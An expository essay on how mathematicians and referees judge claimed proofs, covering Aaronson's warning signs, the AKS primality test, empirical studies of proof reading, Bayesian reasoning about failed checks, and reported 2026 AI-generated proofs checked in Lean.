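Just before this, in January 2014, news spread that the Kazakh mathematician Mukhtarbay Otelbaev had published a long paper in Russian claiming to prove smoothness. He derived it from a general theorem about a class of abstract equations that included Navier–Stokes. This made the paper easier to test, because a critic could ignore fluids and look for any equation that met the theorem's hypotheses but violated its conclusion. Readers found an artificial one, and Otelbaev later acknowledged that an inequality in his proof was wrong. To rescue the theorem by adding hypotheses, he would have needed at least one that holds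 for the real equation and fails for Tao's.

Mathematicians now know that Otelbaev's conclusion was false as well. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, with Lean code, that the equations can develop a singularity (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, notes that this proof concerns the *forced* equations, in which something outside the fluid also pushes on it. That is enough for the prize problem, whose official statement allows a smooth force in an example of blowup. Otelbaev claimed to have covered this case too, since his equations included an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster settled the unforced case in November, also with Lean code. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it, according to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity,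 unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A referee who receives a proof of smoothness today doesn't need the barrier to reject it, because the claim contradicts a theorem. The barrier alone could not have shown that the claim was false, because it would have been equally valid if real fluids always stayed smooth and proving it required a fact nobody had thought to use.

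### Aaronson's ten signs

Most problems have no known barriers, but a referee may still feel that a paper's methods can't be enough. In 2008, Friedland's preprint prompted Aaronson to list ten signs for deciding within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading.

| | Sign that the claim is wrong | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics | Style |
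| 2 | They don't understand the question | Authorship |
| 3 | The approach seems to give something much stronger, perhaps something false | Mathematics |
| 4 | It conflicts with a known impossibility result | Mathematics |
| 5 | "We show" turns into "seems to work" by the end | Style |
| 6 | The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea | Mathematics |
| 7 | It doesn't build on earlier work | Authorship |
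| 8 | It spends many pages on standard material | Style |
| 9 | It dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | Style |
| 10 | The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Mathematics |

The sorting is rough. Signs 2 and 5, for example, can also reveal that the authors proved something other than what they claim.

Signs 3 and 4 are quick versions of tests that can refute a proof. If the critic writes out the parallel argument, or shows that the method falls under a barrier, she doesn't need the other signs. Aaronson spent four months proving a limit on what quantum computers can do, and later used it to reject a paper or two without reading them.

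Signs 6 and 10 rely on the argument that if familiar methods could solve a famous problem, somebody would have solved it already. The strength of this argument depends on how many capable people have tried those methods. One reader thought Friedland's preprint failed this test because countless people must have tried the same approach in the 1970s. Aaronson calls sign 10 the slipperiest of the ten but often the decisive one. He compares it to a friend blindfolding you in Boston, driving for twenty minutes and announcing that you are in Beijing. The comparison makes the sign look somewhat more reliable than it is, because we know how far Beijing is from Boston but not how far a proof of P ≠ NP is from today's mathematics.

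The signs about style and authorship are only correlated with a proof being wrong. Someone who carefully defines 3SAT for an audience of complexity theorists is probably new to the field, and newcomers are less likely to know how earlier attempts failed. Such signs can help a busy reader choose what to read, but they don't show that a proof is wrong. Aaronson's figure that the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs isn't based on a count, and he and a reader between them named three distinguished researchers who didn't use TeX. experimentalmath.info's *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) adds five more signs, mostly of this type, such as a paper thanking no expert for comments.

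AI has made stylistic signs much less useful. A language model can typeset a worthless proof perfectly and give it a long list of references. Correct proofs can also look terrible. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She complained that the paper included irrelevant citations and used earlier results without explaining why they could work "despite impossibility results". The proof has a Lean certificate, although such an unexplained conflict with known limits would have been a serious warning in 2008.

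Aaronson's view of authorship has changed too. In 2008 he deliberately left it out of the list, and in 2010 he told readers not to worry about an author's credentials. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), his working assumption is that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary, because both companies have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean. That track record is better evidence than a university affiliation, but OpenAI still had to withdraw three manuscripts in October.

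### The AKS primality test

The standard example of a correct proof that looked too simple is from August 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, announced a method for deciding whether a number is prime. Its running time is polynomial in the number of digits. Trying all possible divisors is far too slow to meet that bound.

They started from the old fact that a whole number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when n divides every coefficient of (x + 1)ⁿ except the first and last. For n = 5 these coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all divisible by 5. For n = 6 they are 6, 15, 20, 15 and 6, and 6 doesn't divide 15. This test is impractical as it stands, because a 100-digit number would require checking about 10¹⁰⁰ coefficients. The three authors shortened the calculation by keeping only the remainder on division by xʳ − 1, for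 a fairly small r, which leaves only r coefficients. They repeated this with x + 2, x + 3 and so on in place of x + 1. Then they proved that if n has no small factors and isn't a perfect power, passing a modest number of these tests guarantees that n is prime.

A commenter on Aaronson's list objected that this paper also showed signs 6, 7 and 10. Another said that, apart from a few results taken from elsewhere, it used only algebra from a first graduate course. Aaronson replied that he had found the paper credible on first reading, for these reasons:

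- **It had a new idea.** The authors treated primality as a case of testing whether two polynomials are identical. Random trials solve that problem quickly, and they found a way to do without the randomness in this case.
- **There was an explanation for why nobody had done it before.** Researchers had only recently begun to think seriously about removing randomness from such tests.
- **It built on substantial earlier work**, including a difficult estimate by the number theorist Étienne Fouvry.
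- **The result was only slightly stronger than what people already knew.**

The last reason matters most for judging whether a method is too weak. By 2002 there were fast randomised tests for primality, a deterministic test that was only slightly slower than polynomial, and Gary Miller's test from the 1970s, which runs in polynomial time if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The new method only had to improve slightly on these results, whereas no existing result was close to a proof of P ≠ NP.

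The proof was also less self-contained than its reputation suggests, because much of the hard work was in results it used from other fields. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow lists it among papers that use such results, which he simply has to accept.

Aaronson gave these reasons more than five years after the announcement, when everyone knew the proof was right, so they may be tidier than his thinking at the time. But they are specific enough to apply to other papers. A referee who thinks a method is too weak can ask what the new idea is, why others missed it, and how much stronger the theorem is than what people could already prove.

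### Old techniques in recent proofs

For P versus NP, Aaronson's 2010 list makes the third of these questions more precise. If P and NP differ, many weaker statements are also true, and some of them, such as Razborov's bound for monotone circuits, already have proofs. A proof of P ≠ NP should contain these as special cases and also prove some of the unsolved ones. He also asks whether the proof shows why none of the main techniques for fast algorithms solves the hard problem.

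One unsolved statement on that list compared two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two formulas have many more terms but still differ only in that the permanent has no minus signs. The determinant takes polynomially many additions and multiplications. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent needs more, a statement now known as VP ≠ VNP. Many researchers expected a proof to require deep algebraic geometry, which a research programme led by Ketan Mulmuley had been developing for this purpose.

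On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, with Lean code. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It splits the problem into two cases and settles one with an argument about the ranks of matrices and the other by diagonalization, a technique used in 1975 and earlier. Someone who knew only that the proof used diagonalization would have had an excellent reason to apply sign 10, but it would have been a mistake to do so.

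The proof isn't easy, however. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but says that a highly nontrivial "compression" comes before it. Tao has joked about a "law of conservation of difficulty", which says that a hard theorem needs hard work somewhere in its proof. By that standard, a critic should look for where the hard work is done, because she can learn very little from the name of the technique. Aaronson expects diagonalization to avoid the natural proofs barrier, presumably because it targets one specially built object instead of a property that many functions share. He doesn't yet know how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of relativization, and one of his readers asked whether such a barrier exists.

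A month earlier, AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which takes about 2^(Cn log log n/√log n) steps for some constant C, apart from a polynomial factor. This is still far more than polynomial, but it is eventually less than 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler ones. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification within a month.

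This affects two of the signs. Before October, most experts believed that 3SAT takes 2^(cn) steps, but nobody could prove it. The claim is now known to be false, so any paper with it as the main theorem is wrong, whatever its method. An elementary argument about one of the most studied problems in computer science also went unnoticed for 27 years, although sign 6 is based on the assumption that somebody would have found it. Perhaps fewer people had looked than it seemed, because most researchers used the hypothesis to derive other results and had little reason to try to refute it.

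Experts can also misjudge how hard a problem is. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the fastest way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson had never expected that proving the exponent is above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

These cases don't give an error rate for the "too weak" judgement, because nobody has counted the simple-looking papers that readers correctly rejected over the same months. They do weaken the judgement's main premise, that someone would already have found a simple proof. That premise depended on how thoroughly people had searched, and AI systems can now try far more combinations of known ideas than people did.

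P versus NP is still open, and experts disagree about how close a proof is. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow wrote that he won't see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He thinks there are no good approaches, and that VP ≠ VNP doesn't supply one because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation. For example, a randomised program can quickly tell whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the corresponding question for Boolean circuits is NP-complete. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that people once had equally good reasons to think other problems hopeless. Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

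According to Gasarch's post, even if AI systems failed to solve a problem for ten years, that would probably not show that known techniques aren't enough to solve it. The systems might have missed a connection between distant parts of mathematics, or AI companies might have stopped trying.

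## How referees check papers in practice

The disputes over Deolalikar's and Blum's papers were public because the claims were famous. Most papers go to a referee, usually only one, who works in private and reports to a journal's editor. Interviews, surveys and a few small experiments give some idea of what these referees do.

### Where referees look

In the largest study, Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, and collected 100 referee reports on correctness and 120 short opinions on importance. His interviewees said that checking a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, though one remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. Leading journals often ask whether the result is important before they look for someone to check the proof.

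Many interviewees began by saying that they don't read a paper line by line. One looks for its "skeleton", skips steps that standard techniques could clearly handle, and spends his time on the steps he has no idea how to do. Another opens a 70-page paper at page 37, having thought about the problem before and knowing that the difficulty has to be there. A referee applying Tao's "law of conservation of difficulty" would read this way.

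Referees also slow down where something doesn't fit. A small lemma may conflict with what other papers led them to expect, the result may seem "a bit too strong", or the paper may use techniques that they know can't prove it. The last two are close to signs 3 and 10 on Aaronson's list. Aaronson wanted to decide whether a paper was worth reading at all, while Greiffenhagen's editors use these suspicions to decide which pages to read in detail. One editor said that this usually does turn up a problem in the end.

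According to Greiffenhagen's summary, Line Andersen heard much the same from the seven mathematicians she interviewed. Referees compare a paper's results with what they already know, and typically check in detail only those that look surprising or suspicious. The drawback is that plausible results get the least scrutiny. An editor Greiffenhagen interviewed said the difficult cases are papers by very good mathematicians in which everybody expects the theorem to be true but the proof fails in a deep and subtle way.

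Referees read papers by established authors less closely, especially in the area where those authors made their reputation. One editor said that when the author is unknown, a referee also asks whether the method looks capable of proving the kind of statement the paper claims.

These accounts are mostly the recollections of editors at highly ranked journals, and the editors differ in what they expect of referees. In an earlier survey of 13 editors by Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, only about half expected referees to check every detail of a proof.

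### Doubt without an error

Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result, according to Greiffenhagen. More often they get stuck at a gap, and sometimes they disbelieve the whole paper but can't say why it fails. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they both thought was wrong, without finding a mistake. Another editor asked several people for opinions on a paper and got no replies. He eventually learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but hadn't found an error yet, which left the author with no specific objection to answer.

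In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes such a rejection from the author's side. He had submitted a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) The reviewer didn't look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always hide a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer advised him to formalise the argument in Lean with the help of AI.

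Fukui did so, and the last step worked only after he explicitly added an assumption that his manuscript had never proved. He had shown that certain polynomials aren't squares of other polynomials, and had treated this as if it meant their values could never be square numbers. That doesn't follow, because t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number.

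Fukui calls the reviewer's judgement "a forecast" and not "a finding", which seems right. The reviewer didn't name anything false that the argument would imply, so this wasn't a global objection. The reviewer relied on the record of earlier attempts at the same problem, and a correct proof would have received the same letter. The advice about Lean was therefore the most valuable part of the letter, because it gave the author a way to show that the forecast was wrong, if it was.

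Nobody in these studies measured how often referees' global objections are right. We can't estimate this from the interviews, because people probably remember the doubts that led to an error better than the ones that came to nothing. Referees also dropped some of the objections in their written reports. One wrote in the second round, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!", although that objection was local. To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to record each global objection before anyone had located an error, and then follow all the papers, including those that turned out to be correct.

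### Eight mathematicians thinking aloud

Experiments on how mathematicians judge individual steps have used much shorter texts. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight mathematicians at a university in the southern United States, none of them specialists in number theory, up to eight number theory arguments each and asked them to think aloud. He presented four arguments as students' work and four as submissions to an expository journal. Between them, the mathematicians came to 225 statements that they could judge as following or not from what came before.

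| What the mathematician did | Number of times |
|---|---|
| Accepted the statement without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after giving a proof | 15 |
| Accepted it after an informal argument | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Couldn't decide | 6 |

In one of the 19 cases, the statement was that the divisors of a number n that isn't a perfect square can be added in pairs, d together with n/d, for each divisor d below √n. The mathematician didn't understand this and tried n = 8. The divisors are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 15. Only 1 and 2 are below √8, and the pairs 1 + 8 and 2 + 4 also give 15. The mathematician then saw that this works because when two divisors multiply to 8, one is below √8 and the other is above it. The proof had assumed that n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, which 8 doesn't, but the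 same reasoning works for any number that isn't a square.

In seven of the 19 cases, an example led the mathematician to a general reason for accepting the statement. In six, the mathematician looked for a counterexample and accepted the statement after failing to find one. A pattern across several examples was enough in four cases, and a single example was enough in the other two. One participant read that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, checked that 3² + 1 = 10, and kept reading.

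Weber only classified the reasoning behind acceptances, so these figures describe how examples reassure a reader, not how they expose a mistake. But one of the arguments was a false proof that he had written himself. It concerns the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, and concludes that there are infinitely many of them:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many. Multiply them all together and add 4.
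2. The result leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and none of these primes divides it.
3. Every number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that does so too.
4. This is a contradiction.

The third statement is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 but its only prime factor, 3, does not. Anyone who tries the construction on the shortest list, which contains only the prime 5, gets 5 + 4 = 9. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument. They couldn't have done so by refuting the theorem, because there are infinitely many primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

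Judging a research paper is a different task from the one Weber's participants did. They spent at most twenty minutes on any one argument, and having to talk while reading may have changed how they read.

### Different verdicts on the same proof

Mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof is valid, even when it is very short. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave twelve mathematicians at Loughborough University six arguments, five of them Weber's and one new.

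| Argument | Weber's eight | Inglis and Alcock's twelve |
|---|---|---|
| "n × n = 3x, thus 3 divides n" | 2 valid, 5 invalid, 1 no verdict | 5 valid, 7 invalid |
| The same theorem, by checking remainders 1 and 2 | 7 valid, 1 invalid | 7 valid, 5 invalid |
| The integral of 1/x, as a limit of integrals of other powers | Not used | 6 valid, 6 invalid |
| Infinitely many primes with remainder 1 | All invalid | All invalid |

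Both groups also unanimously rejected two other student arguments that contained plain mistakes. Their disagreements were about how much an author may leave out. In the first argument in the table, the author claims that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, but omits the fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Weber's participants all knew this fact, but weren't sure that a student could take it for granted. Some who rejected the integral argument wanted to know how its author defined e and the logarithm. One objection to the remainder argument was only that its author hadn't put things in the right order or explained them.

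Replacing 3 with 4 makes the first of these disagreements more precise. The argument becomes "n × n = 4x, thus 4 divides n", which is false for n = 2. Nothing in the written argument depends on 3 being prime, so the same reasoning would also prove this false claim.

The remainder argument passes the same test. It shows that if n leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 3, then n² isn't a multiple of 3. With 4 in place of 3, a number with remainder 2 has the form 4k + 2, and its square, 16k² + 16k + 4, is a multiple of 4. This step therefore fails for 4, as it should.

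A lenient reader can still accept the first argument by supplying the fact about primes. The test shows what the missing reasoning has to use, though not how much a student may omit. Referees arguing with an author about a gap could often use the test in the same way.

### Whether mathematicians skim first

In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine successful researchers at a large American university. They distinguished "zooming in", which is going line by line and filling in missing steps, from "zooming out", which is grouping the steps into a few methods and asking whether those methods could prove the theorem. One mathematician said that even as a referee he doesn't always have time for all the details. He asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would need to show, then finds the main idea and sees if it will work.

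All nine said examples make them more confident in a proof. One sometimes takes notes in two columns, following the proof in the first and applying its technique to a special case in the second. This tests the argument as well as the theorem. If the technique gives a wrong answer in the special case, there is a mistake somewhere, even if the general steps look plausible.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that most published theorems can be true, even if half of published proofs contain errors, because the overall method is also judged. The figure of half goes back to the half-joking remark that Davis reported. Lamport's count of Bergman's reviews is better evidence for the same point, since far more papers had an error than an incorrect result.

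Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) then surveyed 118 mathematicians at top American departments, who largely agreed with the people interviewed earlier. Inglis and Alcock (2018) report in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* that 92% agreed that they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line.

However, when Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of the twelve mathematicians reading the six short proofs, they found little sign of skimming first. Somebody who skims a proof first should reach its last line early, but on average the mathematicians took half of their reading time to get there. One of them said afterwards that she typically scans a proof before reading it properly, but the recording showed that she hadn't. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines much more often than 18 first-year students did, apparently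 searching for reasons that the author had left out.

Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the mathematicians had frequently skimmed. They objected that averaging hides differences between individual readings, and that the proofs were too short to be a fair test. In *Skimming*, Inglis and Alcock accepted that the proofs were short, but replied that the reanalysis wrongly counted stray glances as skimming. One reader had looked at the last line of a proof after 0.6% of the reading time, but didn't return to it until 51%.

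In their 2018 experiment, Inglis and Alcock asked ten mathematicians to read research papers of 4 to 53 pages from their own fields. Apart from isolated glances, none of them looked at the last third of the paper during the first third of their reading time. They took between 17 and 65 minutes, and Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that this entire reading may be what mathematicians mean by a skim.

Inglis and Alcock have the better evidence about whether people skim the whole text before reading it closely. This matters less for global objections than it might seem. The ten mathematicians were reading to summarise a paper, not to judge it, and they could only move through it one page at a time, which discourages jumping to a later page. A referee can also learn the theorem and the proposed method from the introduction, which may be enough for her to see that the result is too strong, and eye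 movements can't show what she is comparing it with.

But the dispute weakens the interview evidence. Almost everything we know about how referees compare results with what they already know comes from their own accounts. If mathematicians are mistaken about how they read a text, their accounts of how they come to distrust it may be wrong too.

### Errors that come to light through use

Editors told Greiffenhagen that mistakes missed by the referee usually surface when somebody tries to use the result or to prove it by other techniques. Very often that person is the author. One mathematician described a doctoral student presenting his thesis result at the blackboard, where his supervisor saw that it couldn't be true. The student protested that he had checked all his computations. They were correct, but he had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

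This was a global objection, and it applied to the published paper indirectly. The published theorem and the student's reasoning together implied his result, which was false, so either the theorem or the reasoning had to be wrong. The reasoning was sound, so the theorem was wrong. Anyone who builds on a theorem derives one of its implications, usually without intending to test it. A second proof by another method is also a test, because it may give a different answer, as when Koldobsky's Fourier method contradicted Zhang's theorem about the four-dimensional cube.

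A popular theorem goes through many such tests, far more varied than one referee could devise. The people who use it may not examine its proof. In the 2014 survey, 72% of mathematicians said it wasn't uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it. They can still notice that the theorem has led them to something false if they know enough about the consequence. If they don't, the mistake spreads to their own papers, as happened in two of the cases Lamport counted.

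Papers that nobody uses don't get tested in this way. Difficult papers by trusted authors can also go untested for a long time. Fukui gives the example of Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, who found that a central lemma in an important paper he had published years before was false. Voevodsky thought such errors go unnoticed because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years working on foundations for proofs that computers can check.

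If a theorem is true, using it can't expose a mistake in its proof. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had a paper accepted by *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, and found a serious mistake while correcting the printer's proofs. The referee had missed it, and the author withdrew the paper. Two years later someone else proved the result.

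## How much a failed check shows

When Koldobsky's calculation contradicted Zhang's theorem about the four-dimensional cube, mathematicians could tell that one of them had made a mistake, but not which one. Every global objection creates the same situation. The proof is evidence for its conclusion and the objection is evidence against the proof, but fallible people produced both. How much a failed check should lower a reader's confidence in the proof depends on how reliable the proof and the objection each were to begin with.

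### Why a long proof can lose

Suppose a proof has 500 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being sound. The chance that all 500 are sound is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 50,000 steps. A ten-step objection with equally reliable steps has about a 99% chance of being sound. If the proof and the objection conflict, they can't both be sound, and on these figures the proof has only about a 1.5% chance of being sound.

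David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so a demonstration only ever gives us a probability. He observed that a mathematician doesn't fully trust a new proof. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows further when his friends approve, and is greatest when scholars generally accept it.

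Hume then argued that because our estimate of our own reliability is fallible too, we should reduce our confidence to allow for that, then reduce it again because the correction may be wrong, and so on until no belief is left. This doesn't follow, because an uncertain estimate may be too low as easily as too high. If a reader trusts a proof at 90%, but the right figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%, the average is still 90%.

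Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, calls the modern version of Hume's first point the reliability argument. If fallible people write proofs, a proof might be no more reliable than some method that isn't a proof. For example, each round of one randomised test for primes wrongly passes a composite number with probability at most ¼. After 50 independent rounds, the chance of a wrong pass is below 1 in 10³⁰, and no hundred-page proof is nearly that reliable. Hamami accepts the argument but thinks proofs keep an advantage, because mathematicians can keep finding and repairing the mistakes in a proof until none are left.

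The chain of 500 steps also overstates the risk that a real proof fails. It gives a 39% chance of at least one mistake, which happens to be close to the share of papers in which Lamport counted an error, but most of those errors didn't invalidate the theorem.

Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, explains why mathematicians who write informally succeed as often as they do, even though a formal derivation is very long and one bad inference ruins it. He argues that they work in ways that keep mistakes out and make the remaining ones easy to notice. They divide a proof into lemmas that people can understand and test separately, and they generalise to remove irrelevant details. They also collect examples, look for a second route to the same result, and follow the pattern of arguments they already trust. The philosopher Brendan Larvor argues in a reply, *On the unreasonable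 reliability of mathematical inference*, that people who reject Avigad's view of what makes a proof correct can still accept this list.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make.

| Assumption about the 500 steps | Chance that the proof survives |
|---|---|
| Independent, and any mistake is fatal | 61% |
| Independent, but nine in ten mistakes are easy to repair | 95% |
| Any mistake is fatal, but steps stand or fall in groups of ten | 95% |
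| Groups of ten, and nine in ten mistakes are easy to repair | 99.5% |

Several of Avigad's strategies are checks that critics also use, but the author carries them out first. A proof that fails one of them has lost some of the protection that made it more reliable than a plain chain of inferences. This protection is weakest in a long technical argument about newly invented objects, because nobody has examples or older proofs to compare it with.

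### Putting numbers on a check

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a proof is correct, given the result of a check. The calculation uses three numbers: the probability the reader gave the proof of being correct before the check, how often the check catches a wrong proof, and how often it raises a false alarm about a correct one. Nobody has measured the last two for any of these checks, so the figures here are only illustrations.

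Suppose a reader gives each of 1,000 papers a 90% chance of being right, and a check catches 60% of wrong proofs and wrongly flags 2% of right ones.

| | Fail the check | Pass the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Of the 78 papers that fail, 18 are right, so a failed check reduces the reader's trust from 90% to about 23%. A pass raises it only to about 96%.

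If 1 in 1,000 claimed solutions of a famous problem is right, then 100,000 such papers include 100 right ones. Of those, 2 fail the same check, along with 59,940 wrong ones, so a paper that fails has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being right. Among the papers that pass, 98 are right and 39,960 are wrong, so a pass raises the chance only to about 1 in 400.

The right response to a failed check therefore depends on what the paper claims. An editor who rejected every ordinary paper that failed this check would be wrong nearly a quarter of the time, so it would be better to send the objection to the author. If the paper claims to solve a famous problem, a failed check is a good reason to stop reading, but a pass is not much of a reason to spend months on it.

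When a proof fails the check, the false alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. If the check catches 60% of wrong proofs and wrongly flags 2% of right ones, the ordinary paper still has a 23% chance of being right after it fails. That chance would be 60% if the check wrongly flagged 10% of right proofs, and about 3% if it flagged 0.2%. Halving the catch rate to 30%, with false alarms still at 2%, would only raise the chance from 23% to 38%.

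Different objections surely have very different false alarm rates. A verified numerical contradiction, like Brent's test of the false identity at s = 2, almost never occurs for a correct proof. The feeling that a method is too weak must have a much higher rate, since the AKS primality test and the proof of VP ≠ VNP could both have provoked it.

Persistence also produces false alarms. A critic who tries 50 independent checks on a correct proof, each with a 2% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one fail. If she reports only that one, her readers will overestimate how much it shows. Two failures of independent checks are very strong evidence, and would reduce trust in the ordinary paper from 90% to about 1%. But checks by two critics aren't independent if both rely on the same mistaken belief, even if the critics worked separately.

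### Aaronson's 200,000-dollar offer

Experts seldom say how likely they think a new proof is to be right. Aaronson came close in August 2010, when many readers emailed him about Deolalikar's manuscript. In a blog post, *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, he admitted that he hadn't studied it in detail, but offered to add 200,000 dollars of his own if Deolalikar won the million-dollar Clay prize for the proof. He could not easily afford that sum.

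One commenter tried to calculate a probability from the offer. If publicising his confidence was worth $100 to Aaronson, the offer made sense only if the chance of having to pay was at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%. But nobody knows what it was worth to him, and at $10,000 the same calculation gives 5%. Aaronson replied that a proof of P ≠ NP would change his life so much that losing the money would matter little by comparison, and joked that an end to the emails was easily worth the risk. So the offer shows that he thought the proof very unlikely to succeed, but not what probability he gave it.

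Aaronson based his opinion on "long experience with competent but ultimately unsuccessful proof attempts", not on a check, so it is a starting probability, like the forecast by Fukui's reviewer. The check came afterwards, when the experts asked why the argument didn't apply to 2SAT and XORSAT. If the probability started at the commenter's 0.05%, failing the illustrative check above would have lowered it to about 1 in 60,000.

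A few days later, Aaronson described the criticisms in *The ethics of scientific betting*. A distinguished colleague warned that the offer drew attention away from the technical evaluation of the proof and towards snap judgements, and that a scientist who can't identify the flaw should keep his guess to himself. Others called the offer "nasty" and "elitist" because it looked like a permanent vote of no confidence in one man. Aaronson responded by setting an expiry date of 1 January 2019, so that the offer concerned a particular claim and not a person. A commenter objected that bets are normally mutual, but Deolalikar hadn't agreed to anything and would look greedy if he ever collected. On 12 August, Aaronson conceded that the critics were right. People who trusted his motives had learned something from the offer, but it had only made those who thought him arrogant more certain that he was.

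The colleague's rule, though, would keep experts silent until they could name the flaw, so the public would hear nothing from them while journalists were reporting a breakthrough. Aaronson could have published a probability and his reasons for it without staking his house. Another reader suggested a prediction market, where anyone who thought him too pessimistic, including Deolalikar, could have bet on the proof at Aaronson's odds.

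### Rejecting a proof because of its conclusion

In lectures of 1910–11, the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed some principles of Hume's about what people can know. They implied that Moore couldn't know that the pencil in his hand existed. He replied that he was more certain of the pencil than of the principles, so at least one of the principles had to be false.

A global objection has the same form. A reader might give each of 500 steps a 99.9% chance of being sound, but give the conclusion only a 0.1% chance of being true. Her figures for the steps imply at least a 50% chance that all of them are sound, even if they aren't independent. If they are all sound, the conclusion is true, so its chance must also be at least 50%, which contradicts her 0.1%. She has to trust the steps less or the conclusion more, but logic doesn't determine which.

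Moore's critics say he begs the question by assuming that the sceptic's conclusion is false. This charge is not always fair, since the sceptic also assumes his own principles, just as Moore assumes that his pencil exists. Whether it is fair depends on whether someone who rejects an argument because she disbelieves its conclusion has a reason for disbelief that still holds once she takes the argument seriously.

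In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, hoping to refute the assumption. He derived one strange consequence after another and finally rejected it because it was "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". But he had found no contradiction, and he was taking the usual geometry for granted in how he pictured straight lines. Most of what he derived is now standard hyperbolic geometry.

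In October 2026, most computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, largely because nobody had found a fast enough algorithm for 3SAT. Dismissing OpenAI's algorithm because it contradicted the hypothesis would have been circular, since a working algorithm would remove that reason for believing it. Seidel had much stronger grounds for doubting Cauchy's theorem, because Dirichlet's results didn't depend on whether Cauchy was right.

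### Turning a sphere inside out

In 1957 Stephen Smale proved a general theorem about surfaces in three-dimensional space. It implies that a sphere can be turned inside out smoothly if the surface is allowed to pass through itself but not to tear or crease. According to the usual account, his thesis adviser, Raoul Bott, told him that this was obviously wrong.

Bott had a good reason, which is easiest to see for a circle in the plane. A person walking once anticlockwise around a circle turns through one full anticlockwise revolution, counted as +1. On the inside-out circle the same walk goes clockwise and counts as −1. A smooth deformation without corners changes the total turning gradually, but the total is always a whole number of revolutions, so it can't change at all and the circle can't be turned inside out.

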